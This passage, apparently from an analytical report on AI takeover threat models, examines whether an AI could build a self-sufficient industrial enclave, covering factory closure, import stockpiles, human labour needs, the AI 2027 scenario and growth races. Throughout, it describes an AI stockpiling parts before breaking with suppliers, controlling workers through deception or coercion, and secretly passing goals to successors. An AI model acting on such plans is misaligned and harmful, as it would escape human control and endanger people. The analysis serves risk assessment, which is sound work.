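An AI on Earth could obtain the elements it needed much more easily. Water supplies ample hydrogen, and ore deposits contain many metals at far higher concentrations than lunar soil does, so the calculation is better evidence about the value of simple designs than about how many tonnes a factory on Earth would have to dig.

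Turning pure elements into parts, such as silicon into processors, also takes much more work. The study's appendix *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector* assumes an average part mass of 0.1 kilograms, which gives a million parts of perhaps a thousand kinds. Checking that the factory could make each one would have taken tens of thousands of hours, so the team did not try. It argued instead that plaster casting, metal vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining could together make most common types of part, such as bolts, shafts, springs and tubes. The casting robot would have about 30 seconds to mould each part.

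This is a reasonable argument for bolts, but the appendix excludes microelectronics, and the study never produced a closure percentage for its own parts. Its figure of 90–96% closure comes from earlier designs for space factories that made other products and did not copy themselves. Freitas and Gilbreath admit that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy "remains unknown". They observe that the world's industry as a whole can make all its own machines, but this sets only an upper limit on that minimum.

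### Why the last few per cent are hardest

As with Terafab, making a missing part in-house can lengthen the list of things a factory needs. Suppose a design starts with N₀ kinds of part, and that making each kind requires, on average, r new kinds that are not yet on the list. The list then grows to

N = N₀ / (1 − r)

kinds if r is below 1, and never ends if r is 1 or more. A list of 1,000 kinds grows to 2,000 when r is 0.5, to 10,000 when r is 0.9 and to 100,000 when r is 0.99.

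A factory needs few extra kinds of machine to make simple metal parts, because one casting machine can make thousands of different shapes, but it needs many more to make precision parts. The lunar factory's plaster moulds would be accurate to about a tenth of a millimetre, whereas the balls in a good bearing have to be round to within a thousandth of a millimetre or better. Making them takes special grinding machines and gauges, which themselves need good bearings. Chips add even more to the list, because they need very pure chemicals and machines that have hardly any other use.

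Space engineers also have a special reason to import such parts, which they call "vitamins". Launch costs rise with weight, and a box of chips weighs far less than a chip factory. An isolated AI would be concerned with whether anyone would still sell it these parts, not with how much they weigh.

The imports also add up quickly. If c is closure by mass, M is the mass of one factory and the number of factories doubles n times, total imports are

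(1 − c) M (2ⁿ − 1).

A 100-tonne factory with 96% closure needs 4 tonnes of imports per copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 new copies need 4,092 tonnes of imports in total.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy (tonnes) | Imports over ten doublings (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 10,230 |
| 96% | 4 | 4,092 |
| 99% | 1 | 1,023 |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 102 |

Cutting imports tenfold delays the problem by only 3.3 doublings, or a little over three years at the lunar factory's planned pace. Even if growth stopped, the factories would still need imports. At 96% closure, if the imported parts in those 1,024 factories last ten years, replacing them would take about 410 tonnes of imports a year.

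About 160 large shipping containers could hold 4,092 tonnes of chips, bearings and instruments. An AI that stockpiled this much before breaking with its suppliers could multiply its factories a thousandfold without further imports, though the factories would begin to fail as the imported parts wore out. High closure by mass therefore makes stockpiling much more dangerous, even when the AI cannot make the missing parts.

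Closure by value can be very different from closure by mass. If the imported parts cost $1,000 a kilogram and everything else costs $5 a kilogram, the factory's imports are worth $4 million and its own products $480,000. The factory has 96% closure by mass but only about 11% by value.

### Later designs

*Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) starts with equipment that cannot copy itself. A first shipment of 7.7 tonnes would build crude machines from poor alloys, roughly equivalent to those of the 1700s. These would build better ones, and by the sixth generation the industry would need nothing from Earth. People on Earth would control the robots remotely until the machines could operate without them. In the slower version, 12 tonnes of deliveries over about 20 years lead to an industry of 156 tonnes with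 60 humanoid robots. In the faster one, 41 tonnes lead to as many as 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots.

The modellers assumed the rise in closure, setting the share of electronics made on the Moon at 90% in the third generation, then 95%, 99% and finally 100%. They show that the last step was necessary because, without local chip production, the mass of chips launched from Earth would keep growing exponentially along with the industry.

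This assumption is hard to accept for advanced chips because the final industry is so small. TRUMPF puts the weight of one EUV scanner at 180 tonnes, more than the whole 156-tonne industry. Metzger and colleagues expect early lunar chips to be much coarser than those made on Earth, though such chips could control robots and furnaces. They do not estimate what making processors for large AI models would require, and they describe their whole model of the lunar industry as very rough.

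Its timing is also uncertain, because it assumes that each 3D printer could produce half a kilogram of parts an hour, when commercial machines managed 0.10–0.15. At those speeds, a generation could take up to ten years instead of two. The proposed solution is to cast most parts in printed moulds, which would probably be fast enough.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a lunar factory that would start with 5–10 tonnes of equipment: two robots, a small furnace, moulds, mirrors and solar panels. It too would need people to control the construction remotely. The starting mass is therefore not a closure size, because it excludes the operators' skills and the industry that supports them.

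*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a spacecraft that does not aim for full closure. It would mine asteroids and print the mechanical parts for its copies. These parts make up 47 of each copy's 70 kilograms, or about two-thirds. The probe would carry the other 23 kilograms from Earth, including chips, sensors, solar cells, electrical wiring and lenses. It could not make these itself without much more equipment, because machines that can print electronics or solar cells weigh over 100 kilograms, more than the whole probe. Counting only launch costs, the design saves money on missions that need more than about a dozen probes, but copying stops when the imported parts run out.

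Another approach is to replace electronics with something easier to make. The machines in *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) use gears, levers, springs and cams for control, and 18th- and 19th-century manufacturing methods. The paper claims 100% closure "until the 'vitamins' are exhausted", but the vitamins are a stock of critical imports. Mechanical control might be good enough for a machine that repeats a few movements, but it couldn't practically run a language model.

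Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on the same difficulty for many years. In *Are self replicating machines feasible* (2016), he says that a self-copying factory must make every one of its components and every tool used to make them. He has concentrated on electric motors, because nearly every robot and machine tool needs them, and on vacuum tubes, which can replace transistors in some uses and are much simpler to make. His group has printed and tested motor parts on Earth.

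Vacuum tubes could control a motor but would be useless for large AI models. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, used about 18,000 tubes and weighed around 27 tonnes. An H100 processor has 80 billion transistors, more than four million times as many switches. Ellery's work makes a small self-copying machine shop more plausible but does little for an AI's supply of processors. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) builds on it and claims that a lunar factory could achieve full physical closure with some material from asteroids. Nobody has tested this claim with a working factory.

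### What people have built

Machines that assemble copies of themselves have existed for decades, but only with a great deal of help. Freitas and Zachary (1981) cited simple ones that worked in highly specialised surroundings. Borgue and Hein (2020) found that such machines still put together prefabricated parts. The NASA team noted that a robot can be said to copy itself even if its only task is to put the last fuse into an otherwise finished robot.

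The RepRap printer went considerably further. Adrian Bowyer of the University of Bath in England started the project in 2005 to design a cheap 3D printer that could print many of its own plastic parts. In 2008 one printer made the plastic parts for another, which people then assembled. RepRap printed about half its parts by number, excluding nuts, bolts and washers. Its builders had to buy the motors, circuit boards, steel rods, heating elements and plastic.

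RepRap also provides some support for Hanson's view that people rarely choose self-sufficiency. Its open designs helped create a large market for home printers, but most buyers now choose cheaper models with parts from ordinary factories.

Engineers have tested several steps of the lunar designs separately. The NASA team's method of separating minerals worked in early trials with imitation lunar soil. Researchers working with Metzger's team ran equipment for extracting oxygen from soil on Mauna Kea, a volcano in Hawaii, in 2008 and 2010. A printer on the International Space Station has made plastic parts since 2016, and the company Planetary Resources printed an object from meteorite powder. Nobody has combined such steps into a factory that can build another factory from soil, so every published figure for the closure of a whole factory is still an estimate.

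### Living cells as closed loops

Closed loops can be far smaller than any factory. Cyanobacteria are microbes that live on sunlight, water, carbon dioxide and a few minerals. Each cell makes all its own parts, including the machinery that makes the parts, and the fastest strains double in about two hours. The descendants of one cell weighing a trillionth of a gram would outweigh NASA's 100-tonne seed after 67 doublings. That would take less than six days with unlimited light and nutrients, though both would run short long before then.

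Cells manage this partly because they use so few building blocks. A molecular machine called the ribosome makes nearly all of a cell's working parts by joining 20 kinds of amino acid in different orders, so r is very low in the formula for the growth of a parts list. Even so, a cell that makes more of its own inputs needs more kinds of part. A laboratory-built bacterium with 473 genes can reproduce in a rich broth that supplies many ready-made molecules, while *Prochlorococcus*, a cyanobacterium that grows without them, has about 1,700.

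Cells are weaker evidence about the loop an AI would need, because they do not make digital computers or supply a power grid. Binder makes a similar point about algae, which can double every few hours but cannot generate electricity or hold large, stable shapes.

Biology can do somewhat more than this suggests. Electric eels produce pulses of several hundred volts, and cells build human brains, which run on about 20 watts. But nobody knows how to grow tissue that could run the software of an AI trained on digital chips. Engineered microbes, which have made human insulin commercially since the 1980s, might help sooner with parts of the chemical supply chain. If they could make photoresist ingredients pure enough for chip production, a fragment would need one fewer critical import, but it would still need the scanner.

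### Molecular factories

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the American engineer Eric Drexler proposed "assemblers", molecular machines that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them together one after another. With the right instructions, an assembler could copy itself, as a cell does, and also build a very wide range of other objects, including industrial products. Drexler pointed to the ribosome as proof that molecules can carry out programmed construction.

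In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler described a factory with the machines fixed in place. The smallest machines would build tiny blocks from molecules, and larger ones would join the blocks in stages into a finished object. He calculated that a tabletop factory could make products equal to its own mass in about an hour. These could include motors and very small mechanical computers that use sliding rods instead of transistors. In theory, this answers the objection that cells make neither computers nor useful power equipment.

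The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued that Drexler's machines could not work. He said that the tools for placing atoms would also be made of atoms, so they would be too bulky for the available space and would stick to what they were holding. He also observed that ribosomes and enzymes work in water, where they cannot make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler replied that his machines would work without water and would position whole reactive molecules instead of gripping separate atoms.

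This reply weakens the analogy with cells. Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves in water, but the useful products in Drexler's proposal depend on dry machinery that nobody has built. Physicists have moved single atoms with special microscopes since 1989, but these microscopes are large and cannot make any of their own parts. Although none of this rules out Drexler's factory, the best evidence for tiny closed loops comes from cells, which use a different kind of chemistry.

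If someone made such a factory work, estimates of the size of a closed loop based on present industry would no longer apply, because the loop would not need today's steelworks and chip plants. A one-kilogram factory that doubled every hour would exceed 100 tonnes after 17 hours if it had enough energy and raw material. Almost any firm or laboratory could then contain a closed loop, so breaking up large companies would give no protection. Hanson doubts that general-purpose nanofactories could beat specialised producers on cost, but an AI that wanted independence could use them even if they cost more.

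An AI would still have to develop the first one. That would probably take years of experiments with microscopes, pure chemicals and computers from the ordinary economy, so the AI would depend on outside suppliers throughout the research. The warning signs would differ from those of a conventional closed loop, because a molecular chemistry laboratory is much easier to overlook than a row of duplicate factories.

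## How many humans would still be needed: the Cotra and Lee debate and the AI 2027 scenario

The later designs for lunar factories relied on people on Earth to control the robots. A fragment of the economy could similarly rely on people, making all its own goods while workers inside it did whatever the robots could not. Whether its need for those workers would protect anyone depends on how many there are, what they know and where they live.

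An AI that needs tens of millions of people in many countries cannot safely break with the outside world, because most of those people would be part of it. If it needed only 5,000, it could house them beside its factories and keep them there through pay, deception or coercion. At $300,000 each, their wages would come to $1.5 billion a year, about what SpaceX invested every week in the second quarter of 2026. Paying 30 million people $50,000 each would cost a thousand times as much. An AI that needed only a few thousand workers could therefore be independent of everyone else without full automation.

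Large states are an intermediate case. China has more than 700 million workers, so an AI in control of China could find tens of millions without recruiting abroad. But it would have to govern them, and some of the skills it needed might exist only in other countries.

### Ten years or fifty

In June 2026, the magazine Asterisk published a debate about how long AI will need people between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes about AI and has reported on robots for years. Both gave forecasts based on personal judgement. Cotra thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could keep multiplying without any humans. Lee put the chance of this within twenty years below 10%. His median was fifty years, and he gave a 10–20% chance that it would never happen.

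Cotra expects physical automation to follow quickly once AI can do intellectual work. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, she predicted that in the early 2030s AI would probably outperform the best human experts at any job they can do from a computer. Such an AI could direct people to build robots, and the robots might take over the whole process of making more AI within a year or two.

Lee has seen simpler robots take much longer. In about 2020 he visited Starship, whose wheeled robots deliver lunches at four miles an hour, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later the company was far bigger, but its robots were still not everywhere. He thinks they needed no major breakthrough. Waymo's driverless cars handled 99% of situations correctly about a decade ago, and it proved very hard to predict when they would reach 99.99%.

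These companies had to make a profit and share streets with the public. An AI in an industrial enclave would not have to do either, but its machines would need to be very reliable, because it could not get outside help when they failed.

### Hands and control software

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots do little useful work. Cotra suspects that their control software is the main limitation. Lee considers their hands a bigger limitation, because picking up a fragile object requires precise force and human hands have many touch sensors. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned an argument by the roboticist Rodney Brooks that today's sensors cannot record the signals a robot would need to learn from. Engineers might find substitutes, as they did for driverless cars by adding radar and laser sensors to cameras.

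Remote control helps separate the two explanations because a remotely controlled robot combines human intelligence with a robot's body. A reader of *Once robots can do physical jobs*, an online estimate of how fast robot production could grow, points to a student-built robot that can clean a table, empty a dishwasher, fold laundry and cook under remote control. Its parts would cost about $20,000, excluding the operator's equipment. This is decent evidence for Cotra's view, at least for housework, but much weaker evidence about jobs such as connecting fibre-optic cables in crawl spaces, one of Lee's examples.

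Robots have also begun to cope with unfamiliar places on their own. In April 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data, though they still made mistakes. Cotra cites videos from Google DeepMind of robots handling small disturbances around them. None of these demonstrations tested the most relevant abilities, such as repairing a power station or a chip factory.

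Better factory design could compensate for robots' clumsy hands. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026) notes that a robot's form also affects how easy it is to repair. An AI that built new mines and factories could design them around its robots from the start. It would have less freedom with an EUV scanner that ASML designed for human engineers to service.

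### Breakdowns

Lee's other main doubt is whether robots are durable enough. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries, whereas a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its humanoids had worked for about 1,250 hours, or less than eight weeks of continuous running, loading sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory. Figure said the forearm was a leading point of failure.

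The number of people an AI needs depends directly on how reliable its robots are. Suppose it has a million robots, and a person takes five hours to repair each breakdown.

| Time between breakdowns | Full-time repairers needed |
|---|---|
| One week | 125,000 |
| One month | 29,000 |
| One year | 2,400 |

If robots did the repairs instead, and each worked 140 hours a week, weekly breakdowns would take up only about 4% of their time. An AI could therefore manage with quite unreliable robots if they could repair one another and the AI could make the spare parts.

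Today specialists do much of this work. Another reader of *Once robots can do physical jobs* describes flights full of technicians travelling to Monterrey, a Mexican manufacturing centre, to service factory equipment. The reader also calculates that a car running twenty hours a day would cover about a million miles in three years and need 22 times the usual maintenance. The estimate's author conceded that hardware costs might be twice as high as first assumed. Standard designs and local repair shops would lower these costs, but an isolated AI would have to train its own technicians.

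### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know details such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge is tacit, learned through practice and hard to put into words.

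Cotra replied that companies will train AI on these tasks because automating them is profitable, and that future AI may also learn unfamiliar work quickly by reading, experimenting and correcting its mistakes. The Shenzhen laboratory's reliance on former ASML engineers supports Lee's position, though an AI that already operated chip factories could have learned many of their skills.

Lee was not sure automation would be so profitable. He guessed that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people mainly fix problems, so replacing them might not increase output much. Cotra answered that demand from AI companies is already straining TSMC, which gives the industry a strong reason to automate anything that slows the construction of new factories. Her answer is persuasive for TSMC, but less so for the thousands of firms further up the supply chain.

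Collier raised this problem during the debate. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to solve it, much as language models learned many intellectual tasks from one broad training process. In Planned Obsolescence she adds that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that were slow to automate, and that the AI industry would probably adopt the necessary abilities widely within a couple of years of their arrival. That seems optimistic, since ASML alone has 5,100 suppliers.

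A large stock of chips would give an isolated AI several years to make defective chips and learn why they failed. The danger would be a fault that stopped something the AI needed every day, such as its power supply, before the AI had learned to fix it.

### The last 1% of each job

Lee expects companies to automate 95–99% of many jobs and pay people to do the rest. A simple machine bolted to the floor may do nearly everything if someone brings it boxes of parts, and a humanoid robot that replaced that person might cost more than it saved. He therefore sees the number of humanoids in use as a better sign of full automation than general progress in robotics. Cotra thinks specialised robots could also remove much of the remaining human work.

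The people who do the last 1% of the work have to be in the right places. If a mine in Chile needs someone to free a jammed machine, a technician in Texas can't do it. Lee and Cotra offered rough estimates, not measurements, of how many people would be needed. Lee thought an AI society would need tens of millions, though he later said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Cotra guessed that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and wondered whether a more automated one might need only thousands, alongside millions of robots, but Lee did not think so.

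If the work initially took 30 million people, automating 99% of it would leave 300,000, and automating 99.99% would leave 3,000. But these figures assume that people can share the remaining work perfectly. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, allowing for holidays and illness. If the closed loop had 10,000 separate sites and each needed someone on duty, the AI would need 50,000 people, even if they hardly ever had anything to do. With 100 sites, it would need 500.

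Lee's argument is therefore strongest for an industry as scattered as today's. A compact enclave could operate with far fewer people at the same level of automation if it could get all its raw materials nearby. A smaller AI population would also need less labour, although each process would still need someone who understood it.

Having fewer workers could make each one more powerful. If only thirty people know how to repair a chip factory's lenses, they can stop production by refusing to work, and the AI may not be able to tell whether they are sabotaging the repairs. An AI might be safer with 10,000 unskilled workers whom it could easily replace than with those thirty experts.

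Cotra and Lee both considered a society in which people wore cameras and earpieces and an AI told them what to do. Lee thought this could become possible a decade or more before robots could affordably do everything people do, though he hoped people would refuse to live that way. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that AI-directed human labour will come before large-scale robot labour. If these forecasts are right, an AI could need people's physical labour for a long time while needing very little of their expertise.

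### What a count would have to include

Cotra wants someone to map what people and robots do at every stage of AI production and to track how many humans AI still needs. She considers the difference between needing a million people and needing a thousand very important when assessing a takeover, because a small group could consist of willing defectors or people acting under threat.

Employment figures are a poor measure of how many humans an AI would still need. Automated overhead carriers move wafers around chip factories, and staff mostly adjust and repair machines, yet TSMC has more than 80,000 employees. That total includes researchers and people planning new factories, whom an AI could do without for a time. It excludes the ASML engineers who maintain TSMC's scanners.

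Strikes provide a little more evidence. When several thousand Samsung workers went on strike in July 2024, the company said production continued without disruption. But most employees kept working, so the strike does not show how long a chip factory could run with nobody there.

Automation elsewhere is just as uneven. The mining company Rio Tinto has run driverless iron-ore trains in Western Australia since 2018, but people still maintain the trains and tracks. An American nuclear power plant typically has 500 to 800 staff, a large gas-fired plant has a few dozen, and a solar farm can run for long periods with nobody on site. An AI could therefore start to reduce its need for people by choosing solar power, though someone would still have to make the panels.

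There is a better estimate for robot factories. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, calculate that factories making ten million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000–120,000 operators. These numbers exclude people who work for suppliers of parts and materials. At the same ratio, an enclave making only 100,000 robots a year would need 400–1,200 operators, who would fit easily on one site.

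A complete count of jobs would not answer Cotra's question, because some workers save time or money without being essential. The adequacy test in Planned Obsolescence (whether an industry would still produce anything without people) avoids this problem. But no company will stop using all its workers just to run the test, so an industry could reach adequacy without anyone noticing.

### An enclave with official permission

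AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from April 2025, describes how a misaligned AI might use human workers to build an industry that no longer needs them. In the scenario, the American company OpenBrain develops an AI that pursues its own goals and secretly passes them on to its successor. By the end of 2027 the successor far exceeds human abilities, and officials increasingly rely on its advice. America and China then give their AIs special economic zones, where the AIs plan production and the governments waive many of the usual rules.

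| Date in the scenario | What happens | Whose cooperation it requires |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | A committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect AI | OpenBrain and the American government |
| 2028 | Both countries create zones for new factories | Governments, armed forces, investors |
| 2028 | People build the factories under AI direction | Displaced workers, suppliers, human-run mines |
| End of 2028 | The zones make a million robots a month | Owners of existing factories |
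| Late 2029 | More zones open around the world | Other governments and investors |
| Early 2030 | The robot economy expands into areas where people live | Governments that the AI already influences |
| Mid-2030 | The AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Nobody |

In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said the zones would at first pay millions of people. He said a superintelligent AI could watch unskilled workers through their phones and tell them where to put each part. It would also buy or convert car factories, because cars and robots use many similar parts and materials.

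Government permission would remove most of the obstacles a private company faces, and building duplicate factories would look like obeying official policy. High salaries would attract workers, so the AI would not have to coerce them. The scenario's timetable also relies on trade. According to the notes to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, the robot economy at first depends on human mines and on goods and equipment from the ordinary economy, and only later finds its own ore.

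The scenario therefore does not test whether one zone could survive alone, because its AI has the support of two of the world's largest economies until it needs almost nothing from them. Division between America and China fails as a safeguard because both countries' AIs are misaligned and make a deal at humanity's expense, not because either zone network is self-sufficient.

AI 2027 also shows how an AI could depend on humans without that dependence protecting them. It says that December 2027 was probably the last month when people had a plausible chance of keeping control. The AI still needs human workers for perhaps another year or two after that, but hardly anyone refuses to work, because the AI seems helpful and the pay is good.

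### Could robots arrive so quickly?

A million robots a month would be an enormous increase if most of them were humanoids. Denain and Rivière consider what might happen if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027, when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*. They assume that production would by then be about 200,000 humanoids a year. They think that three years after the surge, 1.5–3 million a year is clearly achievable, 5–10 million is plausible and more than 15 million would take unusual luck. In *AI 2027*, robot production reaches an annual rate of 12 million after one year.

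Building new factories causes some of the delay. Denain and Rivière find that China can build one in six to nine months, whereas most Western countries need two years or more. Converting an American car factory takes six to ten months. The supply of precision gearboxes is another limit. Existing suppliers could support only about 500,000 humanoids a year, even if they sold gearboxes to nobody else, and their output would have to rise 24-fold to meet the scenario's figure. Denain and Rivière think a tenfold to thirtyfold increase is possible by 2030, because gearboxes are much easier to make than chips.

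They assume that ordinary people manage the expansion, while *AI 2027* assumes superintelligent managers who convert industry about five times as fast as countries did during the Second World War. Going from 200,000 to 12 million a year is a sixtyfold increase. American synthetic rubber production, the fastest wartime case Denain and Rivière examine, grew 4.65-fold a year. At that pace, a sixtyfold increase would take 2.7 years. The scenario's target is therefore consistent with its assumption about speed, but that assumption is little more than a guess.

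A commenter on *Once robots can do physical jobs* defends a fivefold acceleration by comparing SpaceX with its rival Blue Origin, which seems to move about five times more slowly. The comparison suggests that good management can remove many delays, but some tests and construction work would take time under any manager.

The definition of a robot matters too. Factories already make about 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners, so a million simple robots a month would not be surprising, but they would not replace many miners or electricians. *AI 2027* describes a variety of robots without giving the proportions.

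Estimates based on weight are much higher. *Once robots can do physical jobs* suggests that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years, partly because one car weighs as much as fifteen or more humanoids. Readers objected that a humanoid has many more motors and joints for its weight than a car, and that batteries for a billion robots might need ten times current world lithium production. The author accepted that a kilogram of robot might take twice as much work to make as a kilogram of car.

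An AI might need far fewer than a billion. If it had to replace 30 million workers, and each robot did one person's work and lasted three years, building ten million robots a year would maintain the workforce. If robots lasted only one year, the same output would maintain only ten million, and people would still have to do two-thirds of the work.

The scenario's argument about the growth of the robot economy has a more serious weakness. AI 2027 estimates in its notes that Tesla's Shanghai factory makes 1.5 million tonnes of cars a year and probably weighs well under a million tonnes. It suggests that a robotic economy could therefore perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year. But the factory, like FANUC's, depends on outside suppliers for parts, materials and machines. Binder's calculation, which includes the suppliers, is better evidence for a doubling time of about a year.

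Brooks argues that making a technology work at scale is far harder than making it work for the first few dozen customers, and that supply chains and support services do not expand by themselves. Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way* also reports his doubts about humanoids. People with factory experience make similar objections to the scenario, pointing out that even folding sheet metal is very hard to automate. The scenario's defenders reply that an AI able to do all AI research would probably soon solve such problems. This may be true of the software, but better software would not make worn bearings last longer.

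### Later versions of the forecast

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that he and his co-authors tried to choose the most likely broad course of events but had to fill in details that were individually improbable. He recalls giving the particular goals of their fictional AI a chance of perhaps 10–20%.

They have also revised their forecast dates. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reported that Kokotajlo's median for rapid, AI-driven progress in AI had moved from 2027 to 2028 before the scenario was published. By September 2025 his median for artificial general intelligence was 2029. In August 2026 AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier. These revisions mainly concern when AI will become highly capable, so they add little evidence about how fast it could then build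 an industry.

The AI Futures Project's second scenario, *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, assumes that superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not intervened. If the industrial expansion then took as long as in *AI 2027*, an AI would no longer need people in about 2032 or 2033.

Under the new scenario's plan, the two countries would agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, but robots and weaker AI would still take over most jobs. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. That is about 27 million people, close to Cotra's guess for the number AI needs today, but many of them might have jobs unrelated to keeping AI running.

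## Whether a self-sufficient part could hold out against the rest of the world

An AI can ignore an embargo if its part of the economy makes everything it needs, but it may not survive an attack, and it may never grow strong enough to overtake anyone. A firm could produce everything its AI needs and lose that capacity in a week of air strikes, while a well-defended island state could stay independent for decades with 1% of world output.

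The fragment would be immune to embargo only if it had secure access to ore, water and land. Binder thinks many countries have enough raw materials for an enormous industrial base. Mining is only about 1% of output, so poor deposits would not be much of a problem. A company whose mines depend on government permits would be much less secure.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether a country could come to dominate the world without attacking anyone, just because its economy grew faster. Forethought sets aside military intervention and says it holds its conclusions lightly.

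Two economies that grow at the same constant rate keep the same relative size. After full automation, however, growth may speed up as an economy gets larger, because extra output can pay for more robot workers, which produce still more output. Forethought illustrates this with the formula

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is an economy's starting output and k sets the pace. Each economy's growth rate is then proportional to its size. Suppose two blocs have 60% and 40% of world output, the same k and no trade with each other. By the time the larger bloc has grown tenfold, the smaller one has grown only two and a half times, and the larger one's share has risen to 86%.

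By the same formula, a small fragment that isolates itself grows more slowly than the rest of the world. If it starts with 5% of world output, and the others trade with each other and have the same technology, its share falls to about 0.5% by the time they have grown tenfold. Forethought therefore concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. The United States and its allies together already have that much. The United States alone has about 25%, but Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%.

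No country makes everything it needs, and Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. The leader would then keep its share of world output, and it could recover quickly if its economy doubled every year or faster. But the losses would probably be unequal, because the side with ASML and ZEISS would keep far more of its ability to make advanced chips. The other side would have to relearn skills that extra output does not immediately provide. Forethought thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden break, and a gradual separation would also suit a patient AI.

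Forethought finds another objection more convincing, which is that followers can copy what the leader had to invent. To prevent this, a country would have to block many profitable sales by its own firms. A single AI in charge of a whole fragment could prevent copying more easily because it would have no competing firms to restrain.

A commenter on the forum version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thought that copying the leader's technology would hardly matter. If the leader developed technology a hundred times faster than people do, a six-month lead would equal fifty years of ordinary progress, and a captured robot would be obsolete before human engineers understood it. Even a small country could then outgrow the world, if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked or blockaded it. The essay's author replied that the followers would have AI too, so copying could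 speed up as much as inventing. They disagreed mainly about how good the followers' AI would be. In a divided economy, the other fragments would therefore need capable AI of their own, as well as factories, to keep up.

The two also disagreed about suppliers such as ASML. The author thought ASML might demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months for a rival AI developer to catch up. The commenter thought a superintelligent AI could build the same machines in less than six months by stealing ASML's data, and by bribing its staff and paying its suppliers to help. That seems far too fast, because each mirror in one of ASML's scanners takes months to make.

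An appendix to the essay considers a single company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI. Suppose the company acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before its rivals catch up. To overtake the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion, it would have to double its capital every month, reaching $512 trillion. If its capital doubled once a year, overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years, even if the others' capital didn't grow at all. Forethought called it plausible but unlikely that a company would outgrow the world this way, and later added that this had become somewhat more plausible because the company's AI might by then be much better than human experts.

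### A growth race

Forethought's formula favours large economies, but a small fragment could overtake larger ones if it automated well before they did. As an illustration, suppose a fragment with 5% of world output grows at 69% a year, compounded continuously, so that it doubles every year. The rest of the world grows at 3%. If s is the fragment's starting share, g its growth rate and h the growth rate of the rest, the fragment reaches half of world output after

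T = ln[(1 − s)/s] / (g − h)

years, which is about 4.5 years here.

| Years | Fragment's share if the rest keeps growing at 3% | Fragment's share if the rest grows at 69% from year two |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 28% | 16% |
| 4 | 42% | 16% |
| 5 | 59% | 16% |

One other fragment with 20% of world output would stay ahead on its own if it began growing at 69% within about 2.1 years.

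Starting small delays the fragment less than growing slowly does. With only 0.1% of world output, it would still reach parity in about ten and a half years. The 5% fragment would take almost fifteen years if its output doubled every three years.

A doubling time of one year is close to some of Binder's estimates. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* reaches a similar figure by a rougher method. American manufacturing produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital, so it would take about two years to produce as much capital as it used. Better management by AI might cut this to a year or less. But the estimate leaves out the mines and power plants that supply the factories, and a separate discussion in the same note gives "a few years" instead.

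Growth could also accelerate. Forethought estimates from the history of other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate doubled. The fragment would reach parity in 3.7 years if its growth rate doubled after every three doublings of output. Forethought thinks robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that fast copying is physically possible for something with a brain, but not that factories could approach such speeds within the few years that would decide the outcome.

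The illustration also assumes that both sides can change speed instantly, unlike Binder's model of the transition in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. To match the fragment by year two, the rest of the world would probably have to start converting its industry before the race began, while an enclave designed for growth would have less to convert.

But the assumption that everyone else keeps growing at 3% may be just as unrealistic. Binder argues that stopping automation would be very hard, because any state that banned the robots would lose business to one that allowed them. If he is right, the other fragments would be automating for their own reasons long before they recognised a threat. They would still have people to support, though, while an AI with no human population could reinvest everything it produced. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives an example of two countries that start at the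 same size and could each grow at a rate of 0.80 a year if they reinvested all their output. If one does so and the other reinvests only half, the first produces twice as much as the second after two years.

### From factories to weapons

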